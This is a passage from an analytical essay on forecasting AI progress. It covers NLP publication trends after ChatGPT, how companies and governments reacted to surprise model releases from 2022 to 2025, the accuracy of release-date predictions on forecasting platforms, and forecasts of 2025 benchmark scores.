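So far the gap has closed for older models but not for the newest. BERT, which many small laboratories considered out of reach in 2018, could later run on a laptop. Academics have also kept publishing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers on large general-purpose models from academic institutions and 1,425 from companies. But Google and Microsoft published more than any university, and the number of papers is weak evidence of who can afford to train the strongest models.

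Neither agenda gave dates or rules for judging the outcome, so nobody can score them as forecasts. Checking whether researchers later took up the proposed topics would not be enough, because later papers pursue many suggestions for future work, often within a few years. Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026) found this in *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, using 72,070 suggestions from papers published between 1979 and 2025.

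### What the paper counts show

The interviews describe a sudden break in December 2022. Counts of papers give a more gradual picture, at least on some measures. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, searched 7,650 papers from ten major NLP conferences for any mention of language models. These are their figures for EMNLP:

| EMNLP | Papers | Papers mentioning language models | Share |
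|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 750 | 337 | 45% |
| 2021 | 846 | 454 | 54% |
| 2022 | 827 | 571 | 69% |
| 2023 | 1,047 | 877 | 84% |

The researchers who met in shock in December 2022 had written their papers before ChatGPT came out, and more than two-thirds of those papers already mentioned language models. The share rose by 15 percentage points in the year before the release and by 15 in the year after. (The later rise is somewhat more impressive, because fewer papers were left to convert.)

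The share of papers discussing language models grew, but the models they discussed and the depth of discussion changed more. BERT and its descendants fell from 55% of all mentions of particular models at EMNLP 2020 to 25% in 2023, while the GPT family rose from 5% to 30%. The average paper used the term "language model" or a common abbreviation about four times at ACL in mid-2020 and roughly 27 times at EMNLP 2023, a far larger increase than the growing share of papers would explain. This faster growth also began in 2022, before ChatGPT.

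*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted only papers with language models among their main keywords and found a much more abrupt change. Across five AI conferences there were fewer than 340 such papers a year up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. At ACL, the number of papers labelled "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Part of that rise is probably a change of vocabulary, since many earlier papers used the term "pre-trained language models" for similar systems. The two studies are compatible if many researchers were already using language models as a tool and then made them the subject of their work.

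*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared NLP papers from an earlier and a later period and found that 39 of the 70 topics it identified, covering 62% of the papers, were about equally common in both periods. Work on sentence structure and word meanings had become less common. McCoy's impression that entire types of research had ended may be right about particular tasks but not about most of the field.

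A count of topics also doesn't distinguish researchers who changed their work from people new to the field. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) examined 16,979 papers on language models posted online between January 2018 and September 2023. In 2023, half of the first authors had never written an NLP paper before, up from 41% in 2022, so newcomers produced much of the growth after ChatGPT. Many of them came from computer vision, software engineering or security and brought language models into their own fields.

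In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) followed 4,181 researchers who had published regularly on NLP between 2015 and 2020. On average, they published 76% to 80% of their papers in specialist NLP conferences and journals each year until 2020, and 63% in 2025. The share in general machine-learning conferences and journals rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. The turning point came between 2020 and 2022, so this shift also began before ChatGPT.

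Using broad subject labels, Jurgens attributes 58% of the rise at general machine-learning venues to researchers sending the same kinds of work to different places. With finer labels, however, researchers who moved also changed topics more than those who stayed. Similar papers received 75% to 118% more citations at the general venues, so researchers may have moved as much for recognition as for intellectual reasons, though Jurgens points out that the data do not show their intentions.

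The study also leaves out people who stopped publishing NLP papers in the venues Jurgens tracked. Of 5,403 established authors who otherwise qualified, 1,222, or more than a fifth, published none there from 2021 onwards. Some had presumably finished a doctorate and taken a job where they didn't publish, as happens in any period. The figures cannot show how many left because of language models. None of the students in Dugan's circle quit, but that group is too small to settle the question.

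Paper counts cannot isolate ChatGPT's effect because GPT-4 and several open models followed within months, funding and media attention grew at the same time, and there is no comparable field unaffected by these releases. Some of the declines also started before ChatGPT. For example, papers on neural machine translation at ACL peaked in 2019, before GPT-3.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether publication counts could predict which research topics would surge. They set four criteria using data from 2017 to 2021, then applied them to predict surges between 2023 and 2025. The method identified 63% of the topics that did surge, but only 27% of its predictions were correct, twice the 13.5% expected from picking topics at random. For 2026 to 2028, it predicts surges in reasoning, AI agents and three other topics.

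## How companies and governments reacted to unexpected releases, 2022 to 2025

Google responded to ChatGPT by reassigning staff within weeks, and within a year the British government had hosted an international summit on the dangers of AI. Rival developers also changed their plans in response to two later surprises, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 that November. A change that follows a release may already have been under way, so the most useful evidence is what each organisation was planning before the release.

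### The chatbot Google had not released

Google announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT. Google later let people try three demonstrations in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but these were much more limited than ChatGPT, according to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022).

Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, explained the delay under oath in 2023, when the American government took the company to court over its dominance in search. He said that releasing the technology had not yet seemed responsible "because of concerns about factuality and toxicity". The Justice Department argued that Google had held the technology back to protect its monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Both sides were trying to win a case, and both motives may have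 been real. Grant and Metz, who covered Google's reaction to ChatGPT for *The New York Times*, noted that digital ads had brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue the year before. People who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad.

Google expected to release a chatbot at some point. In autumn 2025 Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said that without ChatGPT it would probably have launched one "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). In another interview, covered by PPC Land, he described the internal version he had seen as "a lot more toxic" and said Google had a higher bar for quality. If he is right, ChatGPT brought Google's chatbot forward by months rather than years. But he was looking back almost three years, and Google has an interest in saying it was nearly ready.

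### The first "code red"

At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google was falling behind. Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, said ChatGPT met a real need but such systems "can make stuff up". Pichai told staff that 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for the use of AI in conversation and search, so the company already had some plans for that year.

Later that month Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". They had a memo and an audio recording, which is better evidence than most accounts of this period offer. Pichai had upended the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Until a conference expected in May, staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments would help develop and release new AI products.

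It is less clear who used the phrase "code red". Search Engine Journal reports that Pichai denied in March 2023 that he had issued one, though he accepted that other people had probably sent emails saying so. The headline of Goldman's article, published more than two years later, attributes the phrase to him. The Justice Department argued that the code red came once Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans to put ChatGPT into the Bing search engine became public. But Grant and Metz had reported the code red before Microsoft announced the expanded deal in January 2023 and the new Bing in February. Microsoft may have added to the pressure, but Google had already started responding to ChatGPT.

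Google created a faster review process for AI projects, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, began helping after years of limited involvement, according to The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023). *Wired*, which spoke to more than 50 current and former employees, reported that Google gave one team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. One of those employees, Sissie Hsiao, said the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz's summary of the *Wired* article.

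### Bard

*An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) announced Bard, Google's response to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. Selected testers got access first, and Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, which Pichai said needed much less computing power and so could serve more people. Soon after the launch, Google promised to move Bard to PaLM, a stronger model it already had. Pichai compared the first version to a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars.

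An advertisement for Google's Bard contained a factual error, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value, as Bove (2023) reports in *A robot's $100 billion error*. Employees called Google's announcement of Bard "rushed" and "botched" on an internal forum, according to messages reported by CNBC and quoted in Slashdot's *Google Employees Criticize CEO For 'Rushed, Botched' Announcement of GPT Competitor Bard*.

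Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president of search, acknowledged Bard's wrong answer in court but rejected a government lawyer's suggestion that Google had rushed Bard out after Microsoft announced its new Bing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023). Google announced Bard a day before Microsoft's event, which supports her on that narrow point. But Google may still have hurried to speak first, since Microsoft had invited reporters to its headquarters. The reported 100-day deadline and the use of a weaker model both suggest haste.

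Google kept up its faster pace after Bard launched. Later in 2023, people who had worked on Bard told *The Information* that legal reviews could now take a single day, and that features that might once have taken three months took a week. The team had grown to several hundred people. These sources were anonymous, but *The New York Times* had also reported faster reviews in March.

### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

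On 20 April 2023 Google merged its two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder. Google Brain had worked on language models for years and was close to the company's products. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had more independence and was best known for AlphaGo and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind.

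In his note to staff, published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis gave speed, closer collaboration and simpler decisions as the reasons for the merger and did not mention ChatGPT. He wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and another executive had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months". According to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*, the two laboratories were already reported in March to be building a model together under the name Gemini, so the merger made an existing collaboration formal.

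It is harder to say whether that collaboration would have begun without ChatGPT. In a July 2023 interview, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, Patel (2023) suggested that Google had merged the laboratories in reaction to ChatGPT and Bing. Hassabis agreed with the order of events but called the link "more indirect". He said the leaders had discussed how mature the technology had become and what resources it would need, including computing power. In a 2026 interview, he emphasized computing power more, saying that even Google did not have enough for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

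The shortage would have come anyway, because the cost of training the largest models was rising every year. But these accounts contain no evidence that Google planned a merger before December 2022, and only two years earlier DeepMind had been seeking more independence from Google. ChatGPT's release most likely determined when Google acted on the shortage. The merged unit released the first Gemini model in December 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis led the unit until August 2026, when he became chairman and Dean left the company.

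Hassabis told Patel that he had been surprised by "the public's appetite" for language models. He said the technology was familiar because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had models of roughly the same ability. OpenAI's staff had also misjudged the demand. Google failed to foresee it despite years of experience with the technology, which suggests that better technical information would not have helped much.

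### The British taskforce and the Bletchley summit

Governments had less technical information than Google and reacted more slowly. The British government first mentioned its Foundation Model Taskforce in a review of defence and foreign policy on 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4. The taskforce could not have been a response to that release, though ChatGPT had been in the news for three months.

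The taskforce's original purpose was also broader than safety. When ministers gave it £100 million in April, they wanted it to build national AI capability and help public services use the technology, as well as to make it safe. In a white paper in March, the government had proposed no new AI law and asked existing regulators to apply general principles, a policy it called "pro-innovation".

The British government's emphasis shifted toward AI safety between late May and September 2023. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six days later all three, along with hundreds of researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak said the government was looking at the warning very carefully, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.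 He then appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written an essay in April urging developers to slow down, to chair the government's AI taskforce. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and concentrated on the risks of the most advanced models.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body that tests advanced models.

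Most of the evidence for what prompted the summit comes from public statements by named officials, which are easy to check but may leave out other motives. In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak cited the warning about extinction and said that companies should not mark their own homework. He also wanted Britain to lead on AI after leaving the European Union, and hosting a summit served that aim regardless of how dangerous he thought AI was.

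The statements suggest that ministers were responding more to experts' warnings than to anything they had seen a model do. Hogarth wrote in September that when he arrived, his department had one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI, so the government had little ability to judge GPT-4 for itself. Some of the experts had been worried for years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave them a much larger audience.

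President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard how software could imitate voices. Reed said that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had also given Biden more to worry about.

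The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and member governments had been drafting rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out, so the law itself was not a reaction to ChatGPT. In June 2023, the European Parliament added specific duties for the developers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses). Britain also redirected an existing plan in response to the surprise, but its plans of early 2023 contained no obvious equivalent of the summit or the Safety Institute.

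### DeepSeek's published price

The training cost estimate that alarmed investors in January 2025 had been public since late December 2024, when DeepSeek released a language model called V3. The accompanying technical report put V3's training at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the report that this figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

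Specialists immediately noticed how small DeepSeek V3's training budget was. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, pointed it out on social media the day the model appeared. Meta had reported 30.8 million chip hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, about eleven times V3's total, although on a somewhat different chip.

DeepSeek then released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, on 20 January. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, and it roughly matched o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had previewed in September. Anyone could download R1's weights (its trained parameters), and DeepSeek charged developers about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for generated text.

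Nvidia's shares rose in the week DeepSeek released R1. They fell 17% the following Monday, 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek's free app had climbed to the top of Apple's American download chart. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips. DeepSeek had published its training cost a month earlier and released R1 a week earlier, so the app's sudden popularity fits the timing of the fall better, though it may simply have led investors to read about the training cost and R1's abilities.

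Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay within days that even the cost was not very surprising. He estimated that the price of training a model to a given ability fell about fourfold a year, which put V3 roughly on the existing trend. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving. Amodei ran a competitor and used the essay to argue for tighter limits on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. His point about the trend is still useful, because a forecaster who had extrapolated falling costs would have expected someone to produce a model like V3.

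The fear that demand for chips would fall did not come true in 2025. On 24 January, three days before the market fell, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for the year. Meta kept that plan after the fall and in April raised the range to between $64 billion and $72 billion. Nvidia's market value passed $4 trillion in July.

Anonymous Meta employees told reporters that the company had set up four "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's methods. On a call on 29 January, Zuckerberg told investors that DeepSeek had done some new things that Meta hoped to use in its own systems. Meta's Llama 4, released in April, used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each word. DeepSeek's V3 used the same design, but Meta may not have copied it from DeepSeek. Other developers had used it earlier, and Zuckerberg said on the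 January call that one of the Llama 4 models had already finished pretraining.

OpenAI's change of policy on open models is easier to connect to DeepSeek. The company had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 January 2025 Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models, although he added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the top priority. He announced an open-weight model in March, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August after two delays. Altman said in March that the company had been thinking about this for a long time, so DeepSeek probably raised the priority of an old idea. In the same Reddit discussion he promised to show users more of the model's reasoning and, more directly than most executives would, credited DeepSeek's R1 with changing OpenAI's mind.

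OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini on the day of the Reddit discussion, but this was not a response, because in December the company had already set the end of January as its target. Not all American developers became more open. Zuckerberg, long the most prominent supporter of open weights among their leaders, wrote in July that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released with open weights.

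### OpenAI's own "code red"

By the end of 2025 Google had recovered enough to alarm OpenAI. Google released Gemini 3 in November, with strong results in mathematics and coding, and added it to its search engine the same day. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, to move more resources into improving ChatGPT. Unlike the pauses of 2026, the code red was meant to speed up work on the company's main product.

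Goldman relays another outlet's account of the leaked memo and names one postponed project, OpenAI's plans for advertising. *The Wall Street Journal* also listed AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly and began testing ads in the United States in February 2026.

Gemini 3 cannot have been the only cause, because Google's chatbot had already reached 650 million monthly users in October, before the model's release. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and since Google's count was monthly, ChatGPT's lead was larger than the difference between the two figures. But OpenAI needed continued growth to satisfy investors. Altman had also warned staff in an earlier memo to expect "rough vibes" as Google recovered, so Google's progress did not completely surprise him.

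The code red also did not produce the model that followed it. Altman promised a new reasoning model for the next week and said that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, too soon after Gemini 3 to have developed it in response. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the company had worked on the model for months and that the extra resources had helped but did not explain the timing. The postponed projects are therefore better evidence of Gemini 3's effect than GPT-5.2 is.

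Altman told CNBC on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that Gemini 3 had affected the company's figures less than it had feared. In a podcast that month, he said OpenAI declared code reds fairly often and had declared one over DeepSeek earlier in the year.

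## Predicting release dates, 2023 to 2026

In December 2025 Sam Altman could promise a new model within days because OpenAI had almost finished it. A release many months away is much harder to date, even for the company releasing it. Developers have still named dates for many systems since 2023, either publicly or through staff who spoke to reporters. Users of question platforms and prediction markets have tried to predict these dates from outside the companies, and some analysts publish yearly predictions and grade them afterwards.

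### Dates from developers and their staff

In March 2024 *Business Insider* reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI would release GPT-5 in the middle of that year. The headline appears in the *‘GPT-5’ directory*, an online list of writing about the model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about 13 months later than the sources had said. Six other systems show how much such errors vary:

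| System | Date given | Who gave it | Actual release | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Mid-2024 | Unnamed sources, March 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | End of 2024 | Elon Musk, July 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 1.5 |
| o3-mini | End of January 2025 | OpenAI, December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 0 |
| gpt-oss | June 2025 | OpenAI, spring 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | Meta's internal plan | Not out by end of 2025 | At least 8 |
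| DeepSeek R2 | Early May 2025 | Unnamed sources, February 2025 | Not out by end of 2025 | At least 7 |
| Apple's new Siri | By June 2025 | Apple, June 2024 | Not out by end of 2025 | At least 6 |

Reuters reported the plan for R2, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported the plan for Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Neither DeepSeek nor Meta had promised those dates in public. Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, also said in August 2025 that Grok 5 would come out before the end of the year. In November he moved the release to the first quarter of 2026.

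None of the seven systems came out early. This is partly a selection effect, since missed dates make news more often than kept ones. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about two weeks after Altman said in February 2025 that it was weeks away, and few people remember that he was right. But developers also have reasons to name early dates. A promised model may keep customers and investors from turning to a rival, and a delay of a few months does the developer little harm.

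In the same February post, Altman said GPT-5 was months away. It came out almost six months later, but his forecast was harder to get wrong because a release after two or eleven months would also have fitted it.

### How forecasts for GPT-4 and GPT-5 moved

In June 2021, Barnett asked Metaculus users to predict when OpenAI would announce GPT-4 (*If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?*, 2021). Only 37 people answered, and their median prediction was 21 August 2022. OpenAI announced GPT-4 almost seven months later, on 14 March 2023. But it had finished training the model in August 2022, the month the forecasters had predicted for the announcement. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, so nobody received a score.

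Forecasts on a later question were much more accurate. dschwarz (2022) asked Metaculus users again in December 2022, in *When will GPT-4 be announced?*, and their final median was 18 March 2023, four days after the announcement. This accuracy is less impressive because a final forecast reflects what people learned while the question was open. On 9 March, a Microsoft executive in Germany had said that GPT-4 would arrive the following week.

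Metaculus users began forecasting GPT-5 the day after GPT-4 came out. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reported that a forecast on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, promptly fell.

Even so, forecasters expected the model far too soon. Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), a linked copy of the main question, closed at the end of 2023 with a median of 25 August 2024. The middle half of the forecast ran from May 2024 to February 2025, and the real date came later. The median was about two months closer to the real date than the estimate *Business Insider*'s sources gave in March 2024.

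Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* listed a probability for each of several deadlines. In September 2024 traders gave GPT-5 a 43% chance of coming out before February 2025 and a 62% chance before March. Drawing a straight line between those two figures puts the 50% point at about 11 February. The same calculation gives the other Manifold dates below, including those from *When will GPT 5 be released?*, where traders bet on the exact month. The last row comes from Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), which had 1,229 participants by the end.

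| Time of forecast | Platform | 50% date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Metaculus | 25 August 2024 | 11 months early |
| September 2024 | Manifold | About 11 February 2025 | 6 months early |
| April 2025 | Manifold | Late June 2025 | 1.5 months early |
| July 2025 | Manifold | About 16 August 2025 | 9 days late |
| August 2025, at closing | Metaculus | 14 August 2025 | 7 days late |

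The questions differed slightly, but the expected date clearly kept moving back. Some of that shift would have happened without any news. If a forecaster gives a model the same chance of release every month, their median date moves back by a month for each month without a release. The forecasts became accurate only in the last few weeks, after Altman said that GPT-5 would probably come out that summer.

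Over the whole time the question was open, the group's forecast for GPT-5 scored 7.0, barely above the zero that Metaculus gives a forecast spread evenly across the possible dates, and −3.1 on the linked copy of the question. It still comfortably beat the typical participant on both.

Forecasters can also predict a release date that is too late. In late 2025, the page for *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024) listed a related question on GPT-6, where the median prediction from 16 people was 9 March 2027. OpenAI had released GPT-6 models by November 2026, more than three months earlier.

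### Thin trading

Prediction markets on release dates have often been small, even when people bet real money. Struct's *Will OpenAI release GPT 4 by May 31*, a record of a contract on the prediction market Polymarket, lists 56 traders and $118,000 in trades. A later contract on whether GPT-5 would be out by 30 April 2025 had 570 traders but only $26,000 in trades, or about $46 per trader, according to Struct's *Will GPT 5 be released by April 30*. In a market that small, nobody can earn much by researching the answer, and one person with a few thousand dollars could probably move the price.

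The number of informed traders may be smaller still. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that about 3% of the site's traders produce its accuracy, while the majority in effect pay for it. If the same share held for these two contracts, about 17 people would have kept the price accurate for GPT-5, and one or two for GPT-4. The true numbers could be quite different, since release dates may attract an unusually large share of people who work in technology.

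Thin trading also leaves obvious mistakes uncorrected. In April 2025, the 38 traders in Manifold's exact-month market still gave GPT-5 a combined chance of almost 2% of coming out between November 2024 and February 2025, months that had already passed. A trader who bet against those months would have earned almost nothing and had to wait for the money. Metaculus has no trading, but its users can neglect old forecasts too. The group's final forecast for GPT-5 put a quarter of the probability before 30 July 2025, even though the model had not come out by then, presumably because some users had never updated their answers.

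### Disputed names

A question about a named model depends on what the developer calls it. Manifold's traders were betting on the model "expected to be called GPT-5", and a model with another name would count only if OpenAI made clear that it was the same one. When OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, a trader asked whether it counted. Another had asked about a hypothetical "GPT-4z" that was no smarter than GPT-4.

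The Polymarket contract used a different rule. It would count a product called "ChatGPT-5o" or a successor that improved on GPT-4 as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but not anything called GPT-4.5. The exact-month market would count a new flagship model under any name if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its numbering. A trader in that market asked about "GPT-Orion", a name based on the codename of a model OpenAI was training.

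OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 as GPT-4.5. If it had used the name GPT-5, Manifold's forecast from the previous September would have been about two weeks off instead of six months. A commenter on *Zachary's shortform*, an internet forum thread, had argued in 2024 that the next model would probably have a name like GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had raised such high expectations for GPT-5.

### Insiders

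Hundreds of people at a developer may know a release date before it is public. If one of them trades on it, the market price becomes more accurate, which helps anyone who only wants a forecast. But the people on the other side of the trade lose money, and they may stop trading if they expect to keep losing. The market then has less money in it, and its price becomes easier to move. Outsiders also can't tell whether a sudden jump in the price comes from an employee, a rumour or someone trying to mislead.

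In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* describes a similar case outside AI, in which Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on the Nobel Peace Prize.

Leaks can have a similar effect. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that Polymarket's traders raised their estimate of the chance that GPT-5.5 would be released by 23 April 2026 from 64% to 93% within a week, after a leak from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. OpenAI released the model on 23 April. The price was useful in the last few days before the release, but it is little evidence about whether traders could have predicted the date in January.

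### A million resolved questions

*The knowability of the future*, by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and four colleagues, is the largest test of forecasting platforms so far. They collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, covering ten years and twelve subjects. The published version appeared in the journal *PNAS* in October 2026.

*Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that forecasts on these platforms were well calibrated overall. However, people overestimated the probability of events involving technology, military conflicts and international relations, and underestimated the probability of events connected with elections. *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (בליזובסקי, 2026) reports the same pattern. Neither account gives a separate result for AI.

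The bias fits the early forecasts for GPT-5, since people who expect a model too soon give too high a probability to each early deadline. It doesn't fit the benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022, which were far too low. "Technology" is a broad category, and many contracts in it are probably about whether a company will do something by a certain date rather than how well a machine will score on a test.

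Gilead and colleagues also found that forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. After that, accuracy improved mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, wrote of the match between probabilities and outcomes, "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objected that giving every sports team a 50% chance could produce an equally close match.

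Decker's objection applies especially to release dates. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the 29th month after the month of GPT-4's release. Suppose a forecaster had said at the start of each of those 29 months that GPT-5 had a 3.4% chance of coming out that month. The forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated, because one in 29 is 3.4%, but they would not have indicated that August 2025 was more likely than any other month.

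### The *State of AI Report*'s yearly predictions

Analysts who publish yearly predictions mostly predict whether something will happen within twelve months, rather than give exact release dates. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has the longest graded record of such predictions. Each edition makes up to ten predictions, which the next edition grades as a hit, a partial or a miss. The report graded its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, which is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials.

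Accuracy on the first 59 predictions varied by subject. With half credit for partly correct predictions, those about industry, which covers products, adoption and what companies do, scored 75%, and those about research scored 63%. Hardware scored 44%, while investment and geopolitics each scored 38%. Investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each, so one different result would change either score a lot. Industry and research together scored 67% on 26 predictions, compared with 41% on 16 for the three weakest subjects.

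Most of the State of AI Report's misses were about timing. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The report marked this as a miss in 2024, though spending later reached that level. Other predictions identified a real trend but named the wrong company, such as one about Apple and on-device AI. One of the best calls, described in the report's *The Calls We Got Right*, was a 2024 prediction that an open alternative would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests. DeepSeek's R1 did so within about three months.

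The score of 57% is hard to interpret. The forecasters choose the predictions and grade themselves, though they publish a reason for every verdict. They say the score shouldn't be compared with a coin flip because most of their predictions concern unlikely events. That is fair, but they don't attach probabilities, so nobody can check whether they were overconfident. The score also counts all correct predictions equally, although correctly predicting something with a 10% chance is worth far more than predicting something nearly certain.

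### Why capability trends give poor release dates

A forecaster who predicted capability growth perfectly would still have missed most of the dates in the first table, because release dates also depend on several other factors.

Release dates depend partly on computing power, because a company needs chips to train a model and many more to serve it to millions of people. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run for R2 on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. When Altman postponed GPT-5 in April 2025, he said that combining its parts was harder than OpenAI had thought and that the company wanted enough capacity to meet the demand it expected.

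Safety testing can delay a release by weeks or months, as it did with GPT-4. In July 2025 Altman delayed gpt-oss for more tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once it released them. In 2026 some developers deliberately delayed models or limited access to them. The description of Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) cited safety testing and technical problems as causes of earlier delays at OpenAI, and traders gave a launch before that date a 19% chance.

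Competition usually brings releases forward. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman said OpenAI would move up some releases, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek wanted R2 out sooner than planned. A rival's launch can shorten a company's schedule without changing what its models can do. Companies also sometimes delay a model because it isn't good enough. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify a release.

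Developers can also replace a promised model with one under another name. In April 2025, Musk announced that an early version of Grok 3.5 would reach subscribers the following week, but xAI skipped it and released Grok 4 in July. DeepSeek added reasoning to its main line of models with V3.1 in August 2025, but this would not have counted as the release of R2 in a prediction market.

For this reason, forecasting what the best public model will be able to do is often safer than forecasting when a particular model will appear. Someone who expected OpenAI to release a model far better than GPT-4 at mathematics by the end of 2024 was right, even if they wrongly expected it to be called GPT-5. OpenAI reported that the new model, o1, scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, its main model at the time.

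## Forecasts for 2025 and how they turned out

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Participants predicted the best score any system would achieve on each of five benchmarks, so they didn't need to guess when particular models would be released. They also forecast risk ratings, company revenue and public concern. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, counted 421 forecasters.

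AI Digest had recruited its forecasters mainly through X and its own newsletter. Nearly three-quarters of them had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Most of the forecasters expected fast progress. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 had given 2047. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction.

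### Five benchmarks

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

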